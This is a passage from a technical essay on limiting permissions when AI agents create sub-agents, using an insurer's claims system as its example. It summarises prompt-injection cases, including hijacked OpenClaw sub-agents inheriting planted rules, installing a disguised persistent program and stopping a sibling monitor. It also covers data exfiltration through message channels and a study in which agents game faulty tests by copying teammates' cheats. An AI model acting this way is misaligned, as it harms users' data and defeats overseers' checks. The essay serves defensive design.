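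For requests between agents that already exist, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for establishing trust between agents, limits a session to the permissions the two agents share. The fraud checker and the payment drafter share none, so neither could ask the other for anything. This prevents a confused deputy but also rules out an ordinary division of labour. In the O'Reilly article, a bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make a transfer. The bookkeeper needs the right to request a transfer but not the power to move money, which only the banking agent needs. The banking agent checks that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper and relies on the bookkeeper to have checked the payer. A bookkeeper that misreads an email can therefore still cause a payment, unless the banking agent also checks where the request started.

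### The right to create agents

The right to create agents can be a separate permission. The insurer's file reader, web searcher and payment drafter never create agents, so they shouldn't have it.

The orchestrator and the fraud checker do need it, so the harness also needs rules for which permissions they may pass on. Tomašev and colleagues call these rules meta-permissions. They suggest that an outside verifier approve the transfer when an agent is competent to use a permission but unable to judge whether another agent should have it.

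Separating use from granting also fixes a problem with the attenuation formula. Because AOrchestra's orchestrator can't open files itself, its children couldn't either under that formula. So let G(x) be the set of permissions that agent x may grant. The rule becomes

P(child) ∪ G(child) ⊆ G(parent),

which means that the parent must be entitled to grant everything the child may do or pass on. G(parent) then replaces P(parent) in the three-way limit as well. The insurer's orchestrator could grant payment drafting without being able to draft a payment itself. A reviewer should still treat D(2,000) as within the orchestrator's reach, because it can create a payment drafter and write its instruction.

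The right to spawn also needs limits on depth, lifetime and budget. For the insurer, the first two might look like this:

| Agent | May create | Levels allowed below it | May grant | Child's credential lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | File reader, fraud checker, payment drafter | 2 | F, H, W, D(2,000), for its own claim | 6 minutes |
| Fraud checker | Web searcher | 1 | W | 3 minutes |
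| All others | Nothing | 0 | Nothing | n/a |

Under InterSAGE's simpler rule for lifetime, a child's credential can't outlast its parent's. This is sensible but may be too loose on its own. Suppose the orchestrator's credential lasts 12 minutes, the fraud checker starts at minute two, and the orchestrator crashes at minute three. The fraud checker could then keep its access for another nine minutes. The six-minute limit in the table would reduce that to five, and ending access sooner would require revoking the credential.

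Budgets need different treatment because agents use them up. An orchestrator with D(2,000) could create three payment drafters, each with D(2,000). All three would satisfy attenuation, but together they could draft $6,000. The parent must therefore divide its budget among its children, as in Zhu and Wang's scheme. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents will fairly often overrun their budgets or ask for more, because precise estimates are hard to make in complex environments.

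An agent shouldn't be able to change any of these limits for itself. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) put the limits in a written specification of how far the set of agents and their permissions may grow, and have control software outside the individual agents enforce it. Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms, including limits on growth.

### How a parent passes on less than it has

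The most established mechanism is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* in January 2020. OAuth is the family of standards behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. For the insurer, an exchange could go as follows:

1. The orchestrator has a token whose subject is the claims department and whose actor is the orchestrator.
2. To start the fraud checker, the harness sends this token to the firm's authorisation server, along with a second token that identifies the fraud checker. It asks for access to the claims history and web search only.
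3. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token. The subject is still the claims department, but the actor is now the fraud checker, with the orchestrator nested inside as an earlier actor.
4. When the fraud checker creates a web searcher, the exchange repeats, and the nested list grows to three names.

The second token in step 2 is optional. Descope, a company that sells login software, explains that an exchange without it produces impersonation. The new token then identifies only the claims department, so the agent does not appear in the record.

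Even a full list of actors is weaker evidence than it appears. Under the standard, a service uses the current actor to decide whether to allow a request and treats the earlier ones as information only. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the path across several exchanges. Whether each token must be narrower than the one before is left to the server's policy. If all the insurer's fraud checkers share one identity, the list shows that a fraud checker acted but not which one.

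Other tokens have the narrowing built in. A macaroon starts with an identifier and a signature that the issuer computes with a secret key K. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, such as "claim 311 only", by using the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₀ = MAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = MAC(s₀, restriction 1)
s₂ = MAC(s₁, restriction 2)

MAC is a function that produces a short code from a key and a message, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The parent gives the child the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. The child can add a third restriction, but to remove the second it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The service that holds K recomputes the chain and checks that the request meets every restriction. Biscuit, a similar format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without the secret used to create it.

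A parent can narrow either kind of token without contacting a server, which suits agents that run for 30 seconds. But the service has to be able to enforce the restrictions. Restricting a token to claim 311 is useless if the claims database can't limit access to a single claim. The parent can also leave the restrictions out, so the harness should add the role's limits itself.

InterSAGE narrows a child's permissions when it issues the child's identity. Each agent has a signed identity card that lists everything it could ever be allowed to do. Trusted software called a kernel holds the agents' private keys. To create a fraud checker, the orchestrator asks the kernel for a child card with H and W. The kernel verifies the orchestrator's card by tracing it back to a central registry, checks that H and W are among the orchestrator's permissions, and checks the depth limit, which a request can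 tighten but not loosen. It then generates a new key pair for the child. The registry issues the child's card, signed with the parent's key, and sets it to expire no later than the parent's. The child also inherits the parent's organisation and deployment environment. Finally, the parent receives the child's card, and the system records the link between the two agents.

Zou and colleagues argue that a signed limit still holds after mistakes that would defeat a policy check at run time. If an administrator accidentally writes a rule that allows every tool, the fraud checker still can't go beyond its card. I think this is a good argument for such a limit, but the limit helps only to the extent that the card is narrow, and their example permissions are as broad as reading files or fetching from the network. They leave detailed proofs, speed measurements and deployment experience to later papers.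 Their design doesn't cover cases where a web page tricks an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions.

### What is a standard and what is still a proposal

| Mechanism | Status | Keeps the child within the parent's permissions? | Record of who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard | Depends on the server's policy | Current actor, with earlier ones for information |
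| MCP authorisation | Project specification, revised July 2026 | No | Client and server, but not the person behind them |
| Bedrock Agents | Commercial product | No | The agent's role, but not the person behind it |
| Macaroons | In production use | Yes | Restrictions, but not who added them |
| InterSAGE | Design paper | Yes | Parent and child |

The MCP and Bedrock entries follow Surapani and colleagues, who found nothing in either that narrows permissions from one agent to the next. They rate macaroon-type tokens as complete for attenuation within their own scope, but found no agent framework that narrows permissions in the same way from the user down to the tools.

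Work on agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is at an early stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, is probably the most advanced document. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and doesn't define a new protocol. In mid-August it was still an individual submission, which anyone can make and which implies no endorsement. By 9 September an IETF working group had adopted it, which makes it the group's own draft but not yet a standard.

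Several individual drafts try to fill the gaps in token exchange. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve the list of actors, which differ in how much of the list each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors across different kinds of token, though the draft was due to expire on 1 November. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines delegation over several steps with evidence of the user's consent. Kumar (2026) specifies narrowed delegation through token exchange but leaves out a ledger for budgets, so a firm would have to build one itself. The O'Reilly author's Agent Identity Protocol, also a draft, puts identity, narrowed permissions and a record of delegation into one token, and has an early open-source implementation.

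The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth, has an agenda for agent identity. Zou and colleagues describe the agenda as a list of gaps and candidate extensions.

### Checking again at every action

A sub-agent can start with the right permissions and later misuse them, so Surapani and colleagues want every tool call checked by software that can refuse it. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email. The checkpoint refuses both because the user delegated only calendar reading and because both requests came from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise the line as an attack.

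For the insurer, a check at creation can establish that the payment drafter is allowed to draft one payment of up to $1,900. Only a check at the time of drafting can compare the actual payee and amount with the claim and confirm that the claim is still open. This second check matters more the longer an agent runs, because a call that was acceptable early in a task may not be acceptable later.

It also matters where the check runs. A check inside the harness can consider the task and what the agent has read, but an agent can avoid it by finding another route to the service. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but a valid token may be the only information it has. The insurer could use both, with the harness comparing each draft with the claim and the payment system separately enforcing the $2,000 limit.

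Checking permissions when a sub-agent is created is useful even if the system also checks each action, because the limit set at creation still holds when someone misconfigures the later checks. The creation check also adds little overhead, since it runs only once per agent.

### What narrow permissions cost

One objection to tight limits is that a parent often can't know what its child will need. The fraud checker might have permission to look up one repair shop, then find that the invoice includes work by a second. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only when an agent needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. MCP's July revision supports something similar by letting a client start with narrow access and request more when a server refuses a call.

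Someone then has to decide whether to grant those requests. If the model requesting a permission also supplies the justification, a manipulated model can use a persuasive argument to gain more authority. Surapani and colleagues regard this circularity as a structural weakness of letting models write their own policies. Approving templates for common tasks in advance avoids the circularity but is less flexible. For instance, the insurer could let the harness extend the fraud checker's access to any business listed on the original invoice. That rule depends on a document in the claim file rather than the model's justification, although a fraudster who writes the invoice could still slightly influence what access is granted.

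Narrow permissions can also cause sub-agents to fail or to request more access. If 2% of the insurer's sub-agents needed a person to approve an extra permission, that would be 80 requests a day, each from an agent that normally finishes within four minutes. People who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, or grant a lasting approval that restores the broad permissions. Surapani and colleagues would keep human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and let software handle the rest.

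Little is known about how often narrow permissions block legitimate work. According to the same review, studies almost never report the rate of wrongful refusals, even though a system that refused everything would score perfectly at stopping attacks. The case for narrow permissions currently rests more on security principles than on measurements of agents at work.

The last objection is that checks cause delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check that considers the task and the chain of delegation may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a single session can include hundreds of tool calls. This seems tolerable for the insurer. If a claim involved 100 calls and each check took 100 milliseconds, the checks would add ten seconds to a 12-minute claim, or about 1.4%. The delay would be proportionally larger for an agent that makes hundreds of very quick calls. Reusing earlier decisions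 or skipping checks on low-risk calls would save time, but an attacker could exploit an outdated decision or overload the slower checks with borderline requests.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are too small to justify this overhead. They suggest that an agent do a task directly when it is short, predictable and low in stakes. The fraud checker could run its own web search, for example, which would avoid creating a sub-agent and granting it permissions. But then the agent that reads strangers' web pages would also have access to the claims history.

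## What limits on each agent guarantee about the whole tree

Giving a fraud checker both claims history and web search creates a risk, even though each permission is reasonable on its own. To find risks like this, the insurer has to look beyond single agents and ask whether any descendant of the orchestrator could ever draft a payment it shouldn't or send a customer's history outside the firm. The checks described so far cover only one spawn or one action at a time, and most of these descendants don't exist yet when a claim arrives.

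### Why there is no general test

Computer scientists first studied this problem in operating systems, where programs start other programs and pass on access to files. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for each object, including the subjects. Each cell lists the rights that one subject has over one object.

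The table changes only through a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a short series of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one of the insurer's commands might test whether agent x may spawn fraud checkers and, if so, create agent y and give it access to the claims history.

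A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. Many leaks are harmless, such as when a new fraud checker is given the permissions it needs, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

They prove that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every list of commands and every starting table. The proof shows that a permission system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

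1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that represents the machine's state.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones.
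4. When the machine moves onto unused tape, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No procedure can decide whether this happens for every machine, so none can decide safety for every permission system. Writing a special analyser for each system doesn't always help either, because Harrison and colleagues show that for at least one list of commands, no procedure can decide safety for every starting table.

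*The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects mistakes in other parts of the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. It also extends that result to narrower questions, such as whether a particular subject can ever get a particular right over a particular object.

The insurer's tree may still be predictable. The result covers all possible rules, and Harrison and colleagues point out that people can still prove individual systems safe. A cap on the number of agents also makes the question decidable, because the table then has a finite number of possible states, though that number can be enormous. Five agents that may each have or lack any of four permissions give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An orchestrator with 20 sub-agents, Claude Code's default limit on how many run at once, gives 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵.

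### Rules that make the question answerable

Later researchers looked for restrictions that would make safety decidable. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reviews several of them.

| Restriction on the rules | Can a procedure always decide safety? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | n/a |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes | Probably exponential time |
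| One operation per command | Yes | Probably exponential time if the commands can vary |
| No deletion, two tests per command | No | n/a |
| No deletion, one test per command | Yes | Not stated |
| The four take-grant rules | Yes | Time proportional to the size of the system |
| Fixed types, with no loops in which type may create which | Yes | Tractable |

Allowing only one operation per command rules out an ordinary spawn, which creates an agent and gives it permissions in the same step. Forbidding only deletion leaves the problem undecidable, so the difficulty doesn't come from agents ending or losing permissions.

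The take-grant model fixes the rules in advance. It represents a system as a graph, with arrows for the rights that each subject has. A subject with the "take" right over another can copy that subject's rights, and one with the "grant" right can share its own rights with the other. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects, and give up rights. Because rights can spread only along certain paths, a procedure can check whether a subject could gain a right by looking for such a path. This check is fast even though subjects can create others without limit.

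Limits on each agent may still fail to limit the whole tree. Bishop defines an island as a group of subjects connected by take or grant rights. If they cooperate, every member can obtain any right that another member has, regardless of which one holds the take or grant right over the other. If each of the insurer's agents had the grant right over the children it created, the whole tree would be one island, and the web searcher could end up with the right to draft payments.

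Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* describes a system closer to agents made from templates. Every subject has a permanent type, and an administrator decides in advance which types may create which others. Safety is then decidable in reasonable time, mainly on the condition that the creation rules contain no loops other than a type creating more of its own type. The insurer's rules meet this condition, but letting the fraud checker create an orchestrator to look into a related claim would introduce a loop.

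A firm could check for loops whenever someone edits the creation rules. The harder requirement is a fixed set of agent types. A coding agent that writes a new template during a session adds a type that no administrator considered, and AOrchestra's orchestrator doesn't use templates at all.

### A ceiling that holds however large the tree grows

A firm can often avoid predicting what the tree will do by proving that one limit always holds. Attenuation, the rule that a child's permissions must lie within its parent's, provides such a limit. Let r be the root of the tree, in this case the orchestrator. The claim is that every agent x in the tree satisfies

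P(x) ⊆ P(r).

The proof is by induction on depth. At depth zero the only agent is r itself, and P(r) ⊆ P(r). Now suppose the claim is true for every agent at depth n. An agent x at depth n + 1 has a parent p at depth n, so

P(x) ⊆ P(p) ⊆ P(r).

The claim is therefore true at every depth, whatever the size of the tree. The same argument works when agents may grant permissions they can't use themselves. The ceiling is then G(r), the set of permissions the root may grant.

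This doesn't contradict Harrison and colleagues, because the question here is easier. A permission outside the root's set can never appear in the tree, but this doesn't determine which agents will receive the permissions inside that set.

The proof also assumes that permissions stay the same after a spawn. Suppose the orchestrator gives the web searcher access to the claim file partway through a claim. The fraud checker that created the searcher doesn't have that access, so the child now has a permission its parent lacks. The searcher is still within the root's ceiling, though, because the orchestrator had that access itself.

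To cover cases like this, the induction has to follow the sequence of grants rather than the depth of the tree. If every agent's permissions lie within the root's original permissions, and the next grant lies within the permissions of the agent that issues it, then this remains true after the grant. But if an employee gives the searcher access to medical records that the orchestrator never had, the limit no longer holds. The limit also depends on what the root had at the start, so if an orchestrator loses access to the claims history, its fraud checker may still have it.

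### What L3M proves

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) try to prove limits like these for a working harness. The Amazon-led team wrote the harness in Lean 4, a language that can check proofs about programs, so a change that breaks a proved property won't build. L3M keeps a ledger of which agents exist, who created each one and what permissions each has received. At start-up, an agent gets an unforgeable token for each of its permissions, such as access to one folder or a list of websites, and tools work only with the matching token. The researchers assume an attacker controls the model and ask what the model could then do.

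When a parent asks to create a child, L3M reads the parent's permissions from the ledger and refuses any request that exceeds them, rather than trimming it to fit. One theorem covers this check, and another shows that no agent can grant itself permissions.

The simple root ceiling turns out to be false in L3M, even one level down. Each agent has its own branches, which are separate lines of work in the Git version-control system. An agent's stored permissions don't list its own branches, but it can share them with its child. The child then has a permission that is missing from the root's stored set, and the researchers give a concrete counterexample. If a₁ to aₙ are the ancestors of agent x, from the root down to its parent, the corrected ceiling is roughly

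P(x) ⊆ P(r) ∪ own(a₁) ∪ … ∪ own(aₙ),

where own(a) is a's own branches and the mailboxes that come with its identity. The correction is small, since it doesn't add access to new websites or services. But it shows how an informal version of the proof can miss permissions that come with an agent's identity.

L3M checks later grants against the issuer, which may be a grandparent, so the theorem shows that a descendant stays within its root's limits but not that it stays within those of every ancestor in between. The theorem doesn't cover ledgers in which a person has added a later grant.

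The budget theorem is narrower. L3M counts budgets in model calls, which a parent lends to its children. For one batch of loans, Eisenach and colleagues prove that

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's limit).

A parent with 100 calls might lend 40 to one child and 30 to another, and keep 30. The theorem covers only this division, although the paper's main guarantees include a limit on everything a subtree can spend. When a child retires, its loan goes back to the parent. If the software mistakenly returned all 40 calls after the child had used 35, the tree could make 135 calls in total. Ruling out such mistakes would take a further proof about later loans and returns.

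| Claim | What L3M's developers proved | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A child can't exceed its parent | Each decision to admit a spawn | Grants after the spawn |
| No descendant exceeds the root | Every ledger that agents can write, with the correction above | Later grants by people |
| A subtree can't outspend its root | One batch of loans | Later loans and returns |
| Agents can't forge tokens | No theorem; checks during the build enforce it | Whether those checks are complete |
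| Tools that agents write add no authority | Each component that the tool's code names directly | Whether malicious code can affect the machine while it loads |

All these results also depend on software that the proofs don't cover, including the Linux kernel, Git and some code that makes system calls. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem about a whole session, and they argue, but don't prove, that the individual checks work together. Their results still provide more assurance than most harnesses offer, because the theorems apply to the code that runs and the paper lists the gaps.

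L3M's limits also reduce what agents can accomplish. In a test of 37 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and three attempts at each, L3M solved 41.7% when the agent could run shell commands without review, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or confine in advance. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. Because L3M was an untuned first version, the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is better evidence of the limits' effect than the gap between L3M and Claude Code.

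### Harmless permissions that combine badly

Even if every proof were complete, the fraud checker could still leak private data. The orchestrator has both of the checker's permissions, but a malicious page that takes control of the checker can make it send a claimant's history to a fraudster's site in a web request. Attenuation doesn't prevent this because it only checks that the parent has each of the child's permissions, not what the child could do by combining them.

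An obvious remedy is to separate permission to use a tool from permission to grant it. The fraud checker could keep the claims history and be allowed to grant web search but not use it. Only the web searcher would then contact outside sites.

Bishop explains that this may not be enough because information can move without any transfer of rights. The take-grant model therefore has separate rules for the movement of information. If one agent can read a file and write to a place that another agent reads, the contents can reach the second agent even though it can't open the file. In the insurer's system, the fraud checker writes the web searcher's instruction. A manipulated fraud checker could include the claimant's history, and the searcher could then send it out. The split helps less if the instruction can carry more information.

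### How much can a message carry?

Eisenach and colleagues derive a limit for a private agent that sends messages to a separate researcher agent with web access. For the insurer, let S be the claims history, M everything the fraud checker sends to the web searcher, E everything the searcher sends outside, and Z the information that is already public. I(S; E | Z) is the average number of bits that someone who knows Z learns about S by seeing E. If M is always exactly k bytes long, then

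I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ entropy(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. The searcher knows nothing about S beyond what is in M and Z, so its output can't reveal more about S than M does. This is called the data-processing inequality.
2. M can't reveal more about S than the total information in M, which is its entropy.
3. A message of k bytes has 8k bits and therefore 2⁸ᵏ possible values, so its entropy is at most 8k bits.

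With a fixed message of 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits can leak for each claim, however many pages the searcher visits.

The limit holds only if the searcher has no other access to the claims history, such as a shared file. The message must have a fixed length, because a variable length could carry information. The number and timing of messages have to count as part of M, unless the system keeps them fixed. If the fraud checker could send the message at any second of its four minutes, the choice of second alone could carry up to log₂(240), or about 7.9, bits. L3M can give the two agents separate permissions, but it doesn't yet enforce a limit on what passes between them.

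A limit of 200 bytes is also generous, because it is enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. Over a day of 1,000 claims, it would allow up to 200,000 bytes to leak, and using a new sub-agent for each claim does not reduce that total.

The opposite danger is that a web page influences the agent that acts on it. For this, Eisenach and colleagues describe a quarantined reader. An ordinary program gives the page to a new sub-agent that has no network access and none of the acting agent's permissions. The program asks one question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It turns any other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear". The acting agent sees only that word, which can carry at most

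log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits.

This limit holds only if the program fixes the three words before the sub-agent reads the page, timing and failures reveal nothing more, and the acting agent doesn't read the page itself. The limit applies to each question separately, so ten questions could let through about 16 bits.

For the insurer, the program could include a yes-or-no check of whether a page shows that the repair shop exists. A hostile page could then no longer make the fraud checker do something else, but it could still cause a false "yes", which may be enough to release a $1,900 payment. This pattern is therefore much better at blocking unexpected instructions than at ensuring that answers are true.

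A menu can also narrow the outgoing channel. If the fraud checker can only pick one of eight prepared searches, its choice carries at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. The searches must not contain private information, or that information counts too. A menu also makes the system less useful, because the fraud checker can't investigate anything left off it.

Eisenach and colleagues have also designed a more general meter, which they haven't built yet. It would count the bytes of each kind of private data an agent reads and the bytes it sends afterward. The agent can't leak more than the smaller of these two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes. Because an agent can't leak data it never received, this is another reason to let the fraud checker see only one claimant's history.

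Some combinations cause harm without any attacker. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a company agent that combines records, support tickets, messages and code changes, and works out something commercially sensitive that none of these sources disclosed. They call a limit on such accumulation an aggregation bound, and found it the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorisation. Of the ten families of mechanisms they rated, only information-flow controls and tokens that record where data came from met it even partially. None of the three system designs they assessed had one. Their search ended in mid-2026, before L3M appeared, but L3M's meter is still only a design.

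## Memory, instructions and habits that pass between agents

A fraud checker can stay within all of these limits and still do the wrong thing because of what its parent told it. A child starts with inherited context, which is text such as instructions, earlier conversation and notes. Attenuation limits the child's permissions, but it doesn't keep this text accurate or up to date.

Suppose the orchestrator on claim 311 reads a repair invoice for $1,900 and starts the fraud checker at minute two. At minute three, the claimant writes that the correct amount is $1,400. The orchestrator now has the right figure, but the fraud checker keeps using $1,900 until minute six. If the orchestrator then copies the amount from the fraud checker's report, the payment drafter can draft a payment of $1,900 without exceeding any permission.

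A child agent can inherit all, some or none of its parent's context. With full inheritance, it starts with everything in the parent's memory, including the conversation and tool results. With partial inheritance, it gets a selection, and with no inheritance, it gets only a task message. The parent writes that message, so even a child with no inherited memory can start from a mistake or a malicious instruction.

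However the parent passes on its memory, the child receives a copy made when it is spawned. Later changes to the parent's memory don't alter the copy, so a correction reaches the child only if someone sends it. Withdrawing a permission is easier because a service can recheck permissions at every call.

### A model of inheritance

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what happens after an attacker takes control of one agent, for example through a web page or chat message that it reads. The paper models the agents as a tree with a main agent at the root and exactly one parent for every other agent. Each agent has a role and a set of capabilities, such as creating other agents or talking to the user. Each sub-agent also has one of the three memory modes and is either one-time or persistent.

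The model also separates session-based agents, which keep a conversation going over many turns, from task-oriented agents, which do one piece of work and report back. Session-based agents are more exposed because they accumulate context and, in the researchers' account of OpenClaw, start with a full copy of the parent agent's context.

Cai and colleagues define three invariants, which are rules that a correct system never breaks:

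1. **Termination.** An agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any agent.
2. **Memory isolation.** A child b of parent a has no more of the parent's memory than its mode allows. If m(x) is the memory of agent x, then m(b) ⊆ m(a) under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) under partial inheritance, and m(b) = ∅ under none. Here σ(a, b) is the selection that the parent makes for this child.
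3. **Resource access.** A child can use only the tools approved for its role, or Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the role and τ gives the tools for each role.

Taken literally, the second rule would forbid a child from reading any file its parent hadn't seen. The rule makes sense only for what a child inherits, not for what it learns later.

Under full inheritance, every new agent copies all of its parent's memory, so a malicious instruction in the main agent's memory reaches every later descendant. This follows from the same induction that shows permissions stay within the root's ceiling. A model may still ignore the instruction. Under partial inheritance, the instruction stops spreading along a branch at the first parent that leaves it out.

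### Four weaknesses in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested these rules on OpenClaw version 3.13 in an isolated container. They kept most of the default settings but turned on command-line access.

| Weakness | What the researchers demonstrated | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | A child created to tell history jokes followed an unrelated rule about reading a file, which only the main agent had received | Pass on only the parts of memory that the child's role is cleared to see |
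| Stale memory | The main agent recorded a shared file as safe although a sub-agent had overwritten it | Keep a shared log of changes and check it before acting |
| No tool limits by role | A child ran a disguised program and set it to start again at the next login | Fix each child's tools at creation and check every call |
| Termination by a sibling | One child stopped another after a plain request to do so | Let only the parent approve the stop |

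The weaknesses are more serious together. A copied instruction reaches the child, and broad access to tools lets the child act on it. Deleting the instruction from the parent's memory doesn't remove the child's copy. The child could also stop a sibling that monitors the others.

The demonstration of stale memory supports only part of the argument it accompanies, because the researchers tested only an outdated view of a shared file. In the most serious case, someone finds and deletes a malicious instruction in the parent, but a running child keeps acting on its copy. This follows from how copying works, but the researchers did not test it.

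The joke test does not show how the rule reached the child. Cai and colleagues explain that in OpenClaw the model decides whether to keep information in the conversation or save it to a database or text file. If the main agent had saved the rule in a file that every agent loads, preventing children from copying the conversation would not have stopped the rule from reaching them.

The researchers repeated the attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five reproduced the core behaviour. They conclude that the fault lies in the harness and that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement in security. The first conclusion is well supported, because the harness blocked none of the actions. The second goes too far, because the researchers showed that the attacks can work but gave no failure rates, so one model might comply every time and another only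 occasionally. They also had to disguise the program to get past a model maker's safeguards, which suggests that the model makes some difference.

Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed. Both create only task-oriented children, so there is no session-based child that could stop a working sibling. Each child starts with a prompt written for its role rather than a copy of the parent's whole memory, which limits what a malicious instruction can reach. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands.

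But neither framework enforces a list of tools for each role or sends corrections to a child agent that is already running. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to missing features, not deliberate security design. If Hermes added long-running child sessions, it could develop the same weaknesses.

### Defences that still need testing

The proposed registry of tools works much like the permission checks described earlier, and nobody can change a child's entry after its creation.

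For memory, the researchers propose dividing the parent's context into labelled segments, such as public, task-local and privileged, and giving a child only the segments its role is cleared for. This depends on correct labels, and the researchers leave the labelling to future work.

These labels also don't show whether a segment is trustworthy, only how sensitive it is. A malicious sentence from a public web page could be labeled "public" and passed to every child. The insurer would need a second label for where the text came from, so that the harness could keep text from outsiders out of a payment drafter's context.

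To deal with stale memory, the parent and its children would share a log that allows additions but no deletions. A child that started at time t₀ could use a piece of context c only if the log shows no revocation after t₀ of the segment containing c. As written, the rule covers only revocations. It would have to cover updates as well to handle the researchers' own example, in which the sub-agent changed the file and nobody revoked it.

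A model may also have drawn conclusions from the text before anyone withdrew it, and those conclusions stay in its working memory. A check that depends on the model looking at the log is therefore weak. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which the harness makes the comparison whenever an agent tries to save or commit something, and rejects or delays work based on an old version of the text. They argue for all these defences on theoretical grounds and don't measure how well any of them works.

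### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw has since closed part of the gap. According to its *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary child now starts with a clean transcript unless the parent asks for a fork, which copies the conversation so far. An older OpenClaw page didn't mention that choice. OpenClaw release 2026.5.22 kept memory, persona and user files out of sub-agents by default, leaving them with two files of instructions and tool notes. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* now lists only one, AGENTS.md.

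A child tied to a chat thread still gets a fork by default, and this seems close to the kind of child in the joke test. An operator who wants such a child to start without one has to say so. OpenClaw recommends using forks sparingly. In the version that runs on Codex, a forked child also receives completed tool output, with any secrets left unmasked.

Corrections still don't reach a running child automatically. When a user types a correction with the steer command, OpenClaw sends it to the main session's current run and not to the sub-agents. The parent then has to pass it on. OpenClaw offers three ways to do this:

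| Type of message | Effect on the child | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | Adds guidance to the current run | Fails if the child is idle |
| Follow-up | Starts or queues another turn | Doesn't redirect the current turn |
| Notify | Queues information for the next turn | Doesn't wake the child or prove that it read the message, and a restart can erase it |

Nested trees make this harder. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* denies ordinary sub-agents the tool for sending these messages, even when they have children of their own. In a tree like the insurer's, the orchestrator could correct the fraud checker, but the fraud checker couldn't pass the correction to its web searcher. The fraud checker would have to cancel the search and start a new one.

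OpenClaw checks a child's access to long-term memory against the current state of every ancestor, and the child loses access if one of them resets. But if an operator changes which tools a particular sender may use, a child already running for that sender normally keeps the old rules. Operators therefore have to know which inherited permissions OpenClaw keeps checking and which it fixes when the child is created.

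Cai and colleagues reported the problems to the frameworks' maintainers before publishing, but it is unclear whether their report prompted the changes. The documentation describes how OpenClaw should behave, but someone would have to repeat the attacks on a current version to check whether it does.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from other agents' work, even when it contains no instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

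Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. In most cases, an automatic check had marked this code as accepted or rejected.

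The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most, depended heavily on what was in the record:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

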